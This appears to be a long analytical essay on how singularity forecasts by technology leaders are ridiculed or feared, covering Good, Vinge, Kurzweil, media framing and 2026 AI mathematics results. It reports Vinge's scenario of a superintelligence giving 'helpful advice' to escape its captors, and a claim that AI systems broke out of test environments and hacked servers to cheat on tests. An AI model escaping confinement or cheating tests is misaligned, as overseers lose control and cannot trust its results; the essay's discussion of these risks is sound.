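# Ridicule and Alarm: How the Public Receives Singularity Predictions from Technology Leaders

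## What singularity forecasts claim, and what can be doubted or feared in them

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself so fast that people can no longer foresee or direct what follows. The term comes from mathematics, where it refers to a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to before the computer, to the American historian Henry Adams, who used the doubling rate of coal extraction as a guide to progress in general and expected the curve to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.

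For decades, mostly mathematicians, novelists and futurists discussed the singularity. Now some leaders of AI companies announce it too. In 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk both said that it had arrived. Some people ridicule such claims, some are alarmed by them, and a fair number express both reactions in the same article. The confusion is partly due to the word "singularity" having several meanings. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories, and public argument draws mainly on three of them.

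### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) made the argument central to singularity forecasts. Suppose someone builds a machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Writers now call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all mental work.

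Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine might manage only a slightly better one, and the next step might be harder than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who counts himself an advocate of Good's version, uses an analogy with nuclear fission to state the missing condition. For the process to sustain itself, each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, improvements, and then the process dies out. If k stays above 1, the total keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. Good's reasoning shows that a feedback loop could exist, but it does not show whether k would exceed 1.

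Good was hopeful. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. His one caution was that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered that proviso hopeless. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also did not expect governments to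 stop the work, because each advance offers such a great military and economic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

Vinge's distinctive claim, though, is that people could not understand a world containing much faster minds with their existing ideas, and that "our models must be discarded" at that point. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a similar gap between itself and humans. Vinge listed several routes to this point besides AI proper, including computer networks that "wake up" and interfaces that make their users superhuman. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said he might be wrong, because if single neurons compute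 far more than most researchers believed, computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress would level off before anything woke up.

Yudkowsky gives the strictest version of the horizon claim. He argues that predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, requires playing chess at its level, so nobody can say what a superhuman mind would do. This seems too strong, because a weak player who cannot guess any of the computer's moves can still predict who will win. Vinge himself discussed how bad the aftermath might be. He named human extinction as one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening one, given how people treat animals. The literature uses the term "existential risk" for the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

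The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the singularity a date and describes it in much friendlier terms. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of a best-selling book, Kurzweil (2005) claims that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twentieth century amounted to only about twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000. He argues that people who extend recent experience in a straight line will always underestimate what is coming. He expects humans to merge with their machines. In his account, growth rates never become infinite and only look like a rupture to "unenhanced" people. He calls the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian and grants that it will also amplify destructive inclinations.

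In a set of questions and answers for the same book, Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the date at 2045 and cites more than twenty years of accurate predictions of his own in support of the method. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, sets out the arithmetic:

- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
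- By the early 2030s a thousand dollars buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's new machines therefore roughly equal the whole human race.
- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶. A trillion dollars then buys 10³⁵, which is a billion times the human total.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the last of these. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a billionfold excess should count as the great disruption when parity, a decade or so earlier, does not. His date therefore depends on the threshold he chose as well as on the curves. The reconstruction also finds no comparison between the speed of software and hardware progress, although Kurzweil agrees that the hardware is useless without the software.

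Yudkowsky argues that the three versions' modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Extending today's computing trends to the end of the century assumes that the future stays predictable after superhuman minds appear, which Vinge denied. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which Good's argument rules out. Kurzweil, unlike Vinge, says that present-day thinking can yield "meaningful insights" into what follows the singularity.

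These differences determine what would count as evidence. A singularity in 2026 would come almost two decades earlier than Kurzweil predicted. It would fall within Vinge's window, but it might be hard to notice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in remarks reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares it to falling into a black hole, where everything seems the same after the traveller passes the point of no return. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered several definitions and judged that AI had met none of them. He complained that, as far as he knew, no chief executive claiming otherwise had said which definition he meant.

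### Frames, standing and credibility

Three terms from the study of communication help to explain why the same forecast lands so differently with different audiences.

A frame is a selective way of presenting an issue. In *Framing*, the standard reference, Entman (1993) writes that frames define problems, diagnose causes, make moral judgments and suggest remedies. His example is American foreign news during the cold war, in which journalists identified civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and support for the other side as the remedy. Entman also describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. In it, 72 percent of subjects chose a programme over a gamble when the researchers described it as saving 200 people for certain, but 22 percent did when they described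 the same programme as letting 400 die.

Omissions shape how a forecast reads as much as emphasis does, and quotations of Good's paragraph are a small example. Vinge and Marcus both include its proviso that the machine be docile. Kurzweil's epigraph quotes Good accurately but stops one clause earlier, at the last invention that people need ever make, and so leaves out the worry about control.

People who share a frame can still favor different policies, and the sociologists Ferree, Gamson and colleagues (2009) warn in *Framing* against assuming otherwise. For example, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Vinge both present advanced AI as a danger to humanity, but Guterres wants it governed globally, while Vinge thought prohibiting it would be futile.

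Someone has standing when the media treat their view on an issue as one that must be reported. *Standing*, a companion chapter by Ferree and colleagues (2009), takes the term from law, where it means the right to bring a challenge in court, and distinguishes it from mere coverage. A group can be described or criticized in the news without getting to offer its own interpretation. Ferree and colleagues write that journalists who aim at objectivity quote the "serious players", people with enough power to affect what happens, and that most would insist their personal attitude to a source doesn't affect whom they quote.

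Credibility is how far an audience believes that a speaker is competent and sincere. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, found that lay people judge experts separately on expertise, integrity and benevolence. Listeners may believe that a billionaire knows the subject and is sincere, but still doubt that the billionaire wishes them well.

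Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how much the name of a source affects persuasion. They gave Yale students articles on four topics and varied only the source named at the end. One article discussed whether anybody could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7 percent had rated trustworthy, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1.3 percent had rated trustworthy. The net share of students who moved towards the article's position was 36 percent when the named source was Oppenheimer and zero when it was *Pravda*.

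The groups were small (25 and 36 students), and the submarine topic showed the largest gap of the four. Across all topics, the figures were 23.0 percent for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones, though on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Students learned about as many facts from either kind of source. After some weeks, they tended to stop connecting a claim with its author, and they no longer discounted the distrusted sources' claims as much as they had at first.

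A speaker can have standing without any credibility. The Week opened its August 2026 round-up with Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and brought in the critics afterwards. Marcus, one of those critics, tells readers not to take the chief executives seriously and mocks journalism that merely reports that a "CEO said a thing", yet he devotes a whole essay to what they said.

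### Four questions that commentary runs together

A reader who calls a singularity forecast absurd, or terrifying, may be answering any of these:

- Will it happen, and if so when?
- Would it be good or bad for people?
- Does the speaker believe it?
- Should the speaker hold this much power over the outcome?

Fisher and Severini distinguish whether AI will transform society from whether the transformation will help or harm, and they complain that public debate skips to the harm. They also argue that technical knowledge can only partly settle whether the transformation will happen. People disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what timescale predictions make sense, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run. Someone can be excellent at training AI systems without having special authority on these questions.

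Four public statements show how different the questions are. In June 2023, responding to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war." He was addressing harm, and he largely assumed that such powerful AI would arrive and relied on the credibility of the people giving the warning.

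The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, divides the pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", by which he means chief executives who would profit from regulation that keeps out competitors. He accepts that the ideologues are sincere but not the opportunists. Neither charge bears directly on the forecast, since an opportunist can be right. Andreessen also has interests of his own, because he invests in AI.

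Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the industry, hold that optimism about transcending humanity through AI rests less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. They doubt the science, but their alarm is about who holds these beliefs and what those people might do with power. They would still have reason to be alarmed if superintelligence were proved impossible.

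Marcus is the most instructive of the four because he addresses nearly every issue. He calls the idea that AI has already reached Good's threshold "laughable", thinks superintelligence is unlikely this decade, and attributes the announcements to the habits of chief executives. He also warns that if superintelligence does come and AI safety has not improved radically, "it could be out of our control", and he blames greed for companies' decision to accelerate. These views are consistent. Rejecting a claim about 2026 does not rule out superintelligence in later decades, and a person who gives disaster a one-in-twenty chance does not expect it but still has good reason to worry.

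The question of power also depends on who counts as powerful. The tech elite are, roughly, the founders, chief executives and large investors who control leading technology companies, but each study defines the group differently. *A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) uses the hundred richest people in technology, as ranked by *Forbes* on 18 August 2017. The list includes hardware makers, venture capitalists and owners of online gambling firms, many of whom have no part in building advanced AI. It excludes heirs, former wives, and anyone in telecoms or media. Only 30 of the hundred had a verified English-language Twitter account, so the study's evidence from tweets comes only from members who chose to talk there.

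Ranking by wealth also misses people whose influence has other sources, such as the salaried head of a laboratory. Geoffrey Hinton was the most cited researcher in computer science when he left Google in May 2023 over fears about AI and signed that year's extinction statement. He has a strong claim to standing and, for many listeners, to credibility, but he would probably not appear on a list of the richest owners.

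## How ridicule of the singularity works

Most jokes about the singularity rest on a checkable argument, usually about whether it will happen at all. The common charges are that believers sound religious, that such forecasts have failed before, that a vivid picture of the future doesn't prove it will happen, and that the technical obstacles are far greater than enthusiasts admit. Some of these charges have held up much better than others.

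### "The rapture of the nerds"

Many evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, in which Christ takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod used the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. In a 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the science journalist John Horgan credited MacLeod with the phrase and called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, a view he has since changed.

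Popular Science's 2014 essay *The End Is A.I.* treats Vinge's paper as secular prophecy and notes that Vinge cites a science-fiction story the way a prophet would cite scripture. Its better point is that singularity predictions skip over how a machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's own novella *True Names*, a scrap of abandoned government software grows into a mind over several years, and the final scene explains this in a few paragraphs. In *The Terminator*, the military system Skynet simply "got smart." A novelist can skip this step, but a forecaster has to prove it, and the essay calls skipping it faith.

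In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared in detail popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Hans Moravec and Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both sharply divide a bad present from a good future, describe believers who feel out of place in the present, and promise that these believers will soon live in a new world in purified bodies. In the modern version, the purified body is a machine. Geraci also argued that such promises bring prestige and money to robotics and AI research. He used the resemblance to explain the appeal of these ideas, not to refute them.

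The resemblance to religion is strongest for Kurzweil, whose readers can hope to live forever. It is weaker for Vinge, who thought human extinction possible and promised nobody salvation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay on fears of technological doom, makes a similar distinction between Christian millenarians, who expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, and their modern counterparts, who expect technology to bring destruction.

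Even if belief in the singularity perfectly resembled religious belief, we would learn little about machines from the resemblance. People's belief in a claim is evidence for it only if they would be less likely to believe it were it false. Perhaps a longing for deliverance would lead people to believe in the singularity whether or not it was coming. If so, an outsider should discount the number and fervour of the believers, but this would not affect the strength of Good's feedback argument, which never relied on them.

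Tracing the singularity to fiction doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says readers know the story of runaway AI because it is a persistent trope of entertainment. That may explain why the story feels familiar. But William Gibson, whose 1984 novel *Neuromancer* popularized the word "cyberspace", has said he knew nothing about computers when he wrote it, and society still came to depend on computer networks.

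In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the joke name "Rapture of the Nerds" for the singularity, but conceded in the same paragraph that it breaks no known law of physics and might even happen if humans survive long enough. He doubted that it was near, and he had trouble with the idea that its machines would be incomprehensible to people.

### Kurzweil's marks

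Kurzweil offers his past accuracy as a reason to trust his method. The science journalist John Rennie examined that record in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). A blogger had suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated three partly correct, two about ten years off, and one wrong. By this count he was right 94.4 percent of the time.

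The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis later claimed 86 percent accuracy for a different list, the 147 predictions then on Wikipedia. The writer Dan Luu graded the same version of the list and got 7 percent.

The graders must disagree about what makes a prediction correct, because lateness does not explain the gap between their scores. Diamandis counted 115 predictions as correct and 12 as off by a year or two, so dropping the late ones still leaves 78 percent. One of Kurzweil's replies shows how such a disagreement can happen. He had forecast that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. When challenged, he answered that some such systems existed, and that the prediction "did not say that all displays would be this way", or even that they would be common. By that standard, one working device makes a prediction correct, so a forecast about almost any gadget already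 in a laboratory would count as a hit. But the forecast was part of a description of life in 2009, so a grader who asks whether people commonly wore such glasses then has to mark it wrong.

The loose rule also makes predictions uninformative. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. The prediction was wrong if he meant it literally. If he meant that computing would move into small everyday devices, it showed no foresight, because, as Rennie points out, this had already happened, and some of the audience probably had such devices in their pockets.

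Luu's other complaint is about Kurzweil's inputs. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. The actual gain at the time was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people can live. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

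The 7 percent is one strict grader's judgment, and it isn't unusual. Everyone Luu sampled from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists did badly, including the physicist Michio Kaku, who got 3 percent. Forecasters with deep knowledge of one field did better, but Luu chose them from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison.

The best counterweight is a comment by Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on a later post by Aaronson. Norvig finds some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and based on little more than the assumption that everything follows an exponential curve. But he also thinks many of them came true and did better than Norvig's own, and he leans towards Kurzweil's side more as time passes. Both observations can be right. Kurzweil used the same method to predict powerful AI and unlimited lifespans by 2011, and it gave no way to tell which prediction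 would come true. That is a good reason to ignore the 2045 date, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to stall.

AI researchers were overconfident long before Kurzweil. Popular Science reports that Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty. In 1970, Marvin Minsky of MIT expected human-level AI in three to eight years. The essay describes this as a cycle of "prophecy and embarrassment." A computer did eventually beat the world chess champion, thirty years after Simon's deadline. These missed dates are a reason to doubt forecasters' timing, but they do not show that the predicted events will never happen.

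### Dooms that did not come

People who mock the alarm can point to more past predictions than people who mock the hope. Palladium lists nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation, and global warming, observes that civilization still stands, and concludes that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. It dates the first widely popular one to the years after the First World War, when pundits across the West worried that ever more powerful weapons would end civilization. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian retelling of a *New York Times* essay, places AI at the end of a more recent series, after climate change and Covid. In each case, the essay argues, people draw a rising line and call it the possible fate of all humanity.

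This is weak statistical evidence. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough chance of 1/(n + 2) for something that has not happened in n trials, which is one in six for Palladium's four dooms. That figure should not be used as an estimate for AI, because the rule treats all the cases as alike and they are not. But it shows that having survived four dooms is little reassurance.

The list also includes cases that are not clear false alarms. Nuclear weapons still exist and warming continues, so those cases remain open. Covid was a real pandemic. Palladium credits some prophets of the 1920s and 1930s with foreseeing what form the bombing of cities would take, although they overrated its strategic effect. Their fears also helped to produce the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building. If people act on a warning and the disaster does not come, the warning can later look like a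 false alarm.

Aaronson raised a deeper problem in 2008. If civilizations typically grow exponentially until they ruin their planets and die, then most people who ever live will live near the end, and all of them can look back on an unbroken record of survival. He meant this as a check on optimism about a glorious future, but it works equally well against treating the absence of past catastrophes as proof of safety.

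Palladium itself says that readers should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from the trend. The fact that past predictions of doom have failed can justify asking for a mechanism and evidence for a new one, but it can't show that the mechanism is missing.

### Pinker and the jet packs

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of the next objection in the same 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. As The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* quotes him, the fact that people can picture a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible." He listed the domed cities, jet-pack commuters and nuclear-powered cars that people imagined in his childhood, none of which arrived, and added: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems."

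Pinker is right that being able to imagine a future isn't evidence for it, and this is a sufficient reply to anyone who supports the singularity only by describing it in detail. It isn't a sufficient reply to Good, who also gave an argument. Pinker's examples are also one-sided, because he chose fantasies that failed and left out ones that came true, such as moon landings and pocket video telephones. The same principle applies to a future much like the present, which is easy to imagine but no more likely for that reason.

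Pinker's remark that processing power is not pixie dust has held up less well. It is literally true, since nothing solves all problems, but processing power has accomplished a great deal more than the image suggests. Much of the progress in AI since about 2012 came from training the same broad kind of system, the neural network, with far more computing power and data.

By October 2026 Pinker was defending a more careful position. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as arguing that believers in superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the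 word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass humans. He adds that Pinker has doubted each further advance since GPT-2 in 2019.

Alexander's reply rebuts the claim that nobody can rank minds, but it does not refute the point about experiments. That point matters least in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory. In UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, the chief executive of Physical Superintelligence, a company that uses AI for research, said that physics, unlike mathematics, needs experiments to confirm what the computer works out. The need for experiments could slow a superhuman scientist considerably, but it would not stop one from existing. It also offers little protection against harms that need no new science, such as breaking into computers.

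### What the technical sceptics expected

Aaronson's 2008 post is the strongest technical case from that period, partly because he shared many of Kurzweil's values. He did not object to defeating death or to granting rights to witty machines. He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity, and the most important came from his own field.

Aaronson compared human-level AI to P versus NP, the long-standing question in theoretical computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) uses the example of a Sudoku, which takes seconds to check and much longer to fill in. Aaronson wrote that he did not spend his days on P versus NP because researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that had to come first, and he saw human-level AI the same way. Forced to guess, he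 predicted "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments. He wrote that people who don't know how to build something will find it hard, then mistake that feeling for knowledge that it is far away. Powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still did five years before. This is a good argument against Aaronson's estimate of centuries, and equally against Kurzweil's prediction of 2045. Yudkowsky did not foresee how AI would advance either. According to Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Yudkowsky expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but companies made neural networks bigger instead.

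Other sceptics thought that building a superior intelligence required understanding the brain first. Popular Science argued in 2014 that nobody understood biological intelligence, so nobody could be close to building a superior version. The premise is still largely true, but the conclusion does not follow, because engineers have built capable systems without copying the brain and, Aaronson says, without a theory that predicts which abilities will appear at which size.

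The Daily Omnivore cites the physicists Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner, who argued that innovation was slowing and that heat was limiting the speed of computer chips. Luu agrees about the chips and says undergraduates were already learning this when Kurzweil was promising ever faster acceleration. The critics were right about chip speeds, but AI advanced anyway because developers could run many processors in parallel and spend more money.

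The most testable expectation in the Popular Science essay comes from Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist. Deep Blue could play chess and IBM's Watson could win a quiz show, but neither could do what the other did. Naam concluded that the field was "just building better and better specialized systems" and was not heading towards general AI at all. The essay added that building more specialized systems would never produce creative thought.

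Mathematical results from 2026 contradict both claims. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from across mathematics. Aaronson (2026) reports in "The Mathocalypse" that they came from the company's latest internal model, which it was considering for release to ordinary ChatGPT customers, and not from a machine built for the purpose. The model tried about 4,000 problems, with roughly three hours' worth of computing on each, and solved about one in ten. OpenAI withdrew one of them, a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

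In the same post Aaronson mocked the sceptics he expected to call the results glorified puzzles and point out that there was "still no Riemann Hypothesis". That conjecture, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the greatest open problem in their field. About six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's maintainers certified the proof within a day.

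In December 2023 the physicist Mark Srednicki, a sceptic, proposed a test in this area. He commented under Aaronson's post that he saw no sign of human-level AI, and his benchmark was a machine that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone. The theorem gives roughly how many primes lie below a large number, and the Riemann hypothesis limits how far that estimate can be off. Nobody has run the test itself, because current models were trained on the known proofs, but the 2026 proof was far harder than the one Srednicki asked for. Alpöge steered the work, so the proof is evidence of what a person and a machine can do together.

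Several objections still stand. Aaronson himself disputed Vinge's claim that people could not comprehend superhuman minds. He wrote in 2008 that above a modest threshold, every computer can simulate every other, only faster or slower. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than a human one would make history hard to follow, he argued, but people could still follow it "in extreme slow motion."

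The autumn of 2026 looked rather like that. OpenAI's results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. When she first saw the proof, she described part of it as "alien craziness". Within four weeks, with help from colleagues and an AI model, she was explaining it at a whiteboard.

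The Riemann proof is a harder case. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 97 years to read its 17 million lines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which would take about five months at the same pace. Reading the proof is not the same as understanding it, and it matters that people relied on the machine to make its own work readable. So far, the situation is closer to slow motion than to a horizon beyond which people can't see.

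Another objection that still holds is that discoveries can take a long time to become useful. In a 2006 paper that The Daily Omnivore summarizes, Andrew Kennedy pointed out that new technologies have to connect with what already exists. His example was nuclear fusion, which physicists understood in 1935 but had not turned into a working power plant 75 years later. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

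The most important objection to Good's argument is that improvement may not feed on itself strongly enough. Naam made this point with a programmer's joke that nobody presses "compile" and watches the program bootstrap itself "to godhood." Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* reports that Anthropic's models wrote 80 percent of the company's new code in May 2026, and suggests that AI may be close to improving itself without supervision. That is much closer to Good's loop than anything Naam could have seen in 2014, but the share of code that models write does not show that the loop can sustain itself. A person can accept every proof of 2026 and still agree with Marcus, who told Altman and Musk in a reply that the singularity has not happened.

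### A sceptic who moved

Aaronson never thought superhuman AI impossible. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that he had neither endorsed nor dismissed the view that AI could end humanity, and that he saw no reason for the brain to be the limit of intelligence, since brains are constrained by a small energy supply and the size of the birth canal. He doubted the timing. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", so human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away.

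Taken literally, this humble-sounding view should have worried Aaronson more than it did. Someone who thinks the singularity is equally likely to arrive in 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years, or 1,000 to 10,000 years gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within the lifetimes of people already born. In 2023, Aaronson recognized that he had mistakenly put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who predicted continuity. He concluded that ignorance about the future is no excuse for assuming in practice that things will stay the same.

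He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what language models could do. By his account, this was before he took a position at OpenAI, where he ended up working on AI safety for two years, a job that might lead a suspicious reader to discount his views. Both sides ridiculed him for the change. Some commenters told him he had failed to see that GPT-3 was a mere parrot, while people who feared AI dug out the 2009 recording and mocked him for that. He jokingly put the chance of the classic scenario, in which superintelligent AI destroys humanity, at 2 percent. He said he had taken the geometric mean of the 50 percent that one set of friends thought sane and the 0.1 percent that the others did, so that both camps would sneer at him equally.

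Aaronson's later steps followed results in his own field. In September 2025, he wrote that AI could help him get unstuck on a kind of proof he specialized in but almost certainly could not write the whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro solved a problem about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, called it one of the central open problems of its area. When the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers treated the result as momentous, some of Aaronson's commenters decided that neither Gowers nor Erdős had been a real mathematician. It is hard to see what result could have changed their minds.

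By August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was writing without irony about a race "toward the Singularity". He noted that AI systems had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers, which people had once ridiculed Yudkowsky's circle for predicting. He added that the systems did it to cheat on tests and had no strange goals of their own. He doubted that this was humanity's last year, but thought it was clearly the last year of mathematical research as he had known it.

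In November an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague had posed eighteen years earlier. UA.News reports that he accepted the proof without fully understanding it. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since 1979. In 2008 Aaronson had chosen P versus NP to show how distant human-level AI was. That problem is still unsolved, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he now felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off.

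## Fear of the machine and fear of the people building it

Aaronson began to take AI more seriously when machines did things he had not expected. But few people can check a proof in complexity theory, so most have to judge by who is speaking. Between 2000 and 2023, a series of celebrated engineers and scientists said publicly that advanced AI might end humanity, and each made it easier for reporters to treat the idea as news. They fear the machine because they think the forecast may be right and the result very bad.

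Other people don't believe the forecast but are alarmed by what its rich and well-connected believers and promoters will do. People voiced this fear of the makers more loudly in 2025, but it was already present in the first of the famous warnings.

### Bill Joy in the hotel bar

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, talked with Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Joy had previously dismissed talk of thinking robots as science fiction, but he was taken aback to hear it "from someone I respected", as Joy (2000) recalls in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about a utopia in which people become nearly immortal by merging with machines. Joy accepted the forecast but felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

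The timetable in Joy's essay, published in *Wired* in April 2000, depends on progress in computer chips. Joy had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to reach physical limits around 2010. Then advances in molecular electronics, which would use single molecules as components, convinced him that progress could continue at the same rate for another thirty years. Doubling every eighteen months would allow twenty doublings in that time, so he expected the machines of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for intelligent robots.

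Joy most feared technologies that could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or a molecule-sized machine might make more of itself, and a small group with the right knowledge could start the process without rare materials or large facilities. He proposed "relinquishment", a decision to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons built on that decision.

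One passage in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy more than the rest. It describes two futures, the first dreaded by people who fear the machine and the second by people who fear its makers. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because machines make better ones, until turning the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second, "a tiny elite" of humans keeps control and no longer needs anyone else's work. The reader learns only on turning the page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy began handing friends the book and watching them discover who had written the passage. This informal test resembled Hovland and Weiss's experiment, which also named the source at the end. Joy decided that Kaczynski was certainly a Luddite, but that saying so did not answer his argument.

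Joy had written software that much of the internet ran on, so nobody could easily call him an enemy of technology. Brown and Duguid (2000) made the same point in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, where they called him "an awe-inspiring technologist" and wrote that everybody needed to listen. They also noted that his essay appeared in *Wired*, which had promoted the digital age for most of a decade.

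John Seely Brown, then the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, acknowledged Joy's standing but argued that he considered technology in isolation from society. In the 1950s, they noted, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, and pessimists had predicted nuclear apocalypse. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then greatly slowed nuclear development. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though the first step made all the later ones trivial.

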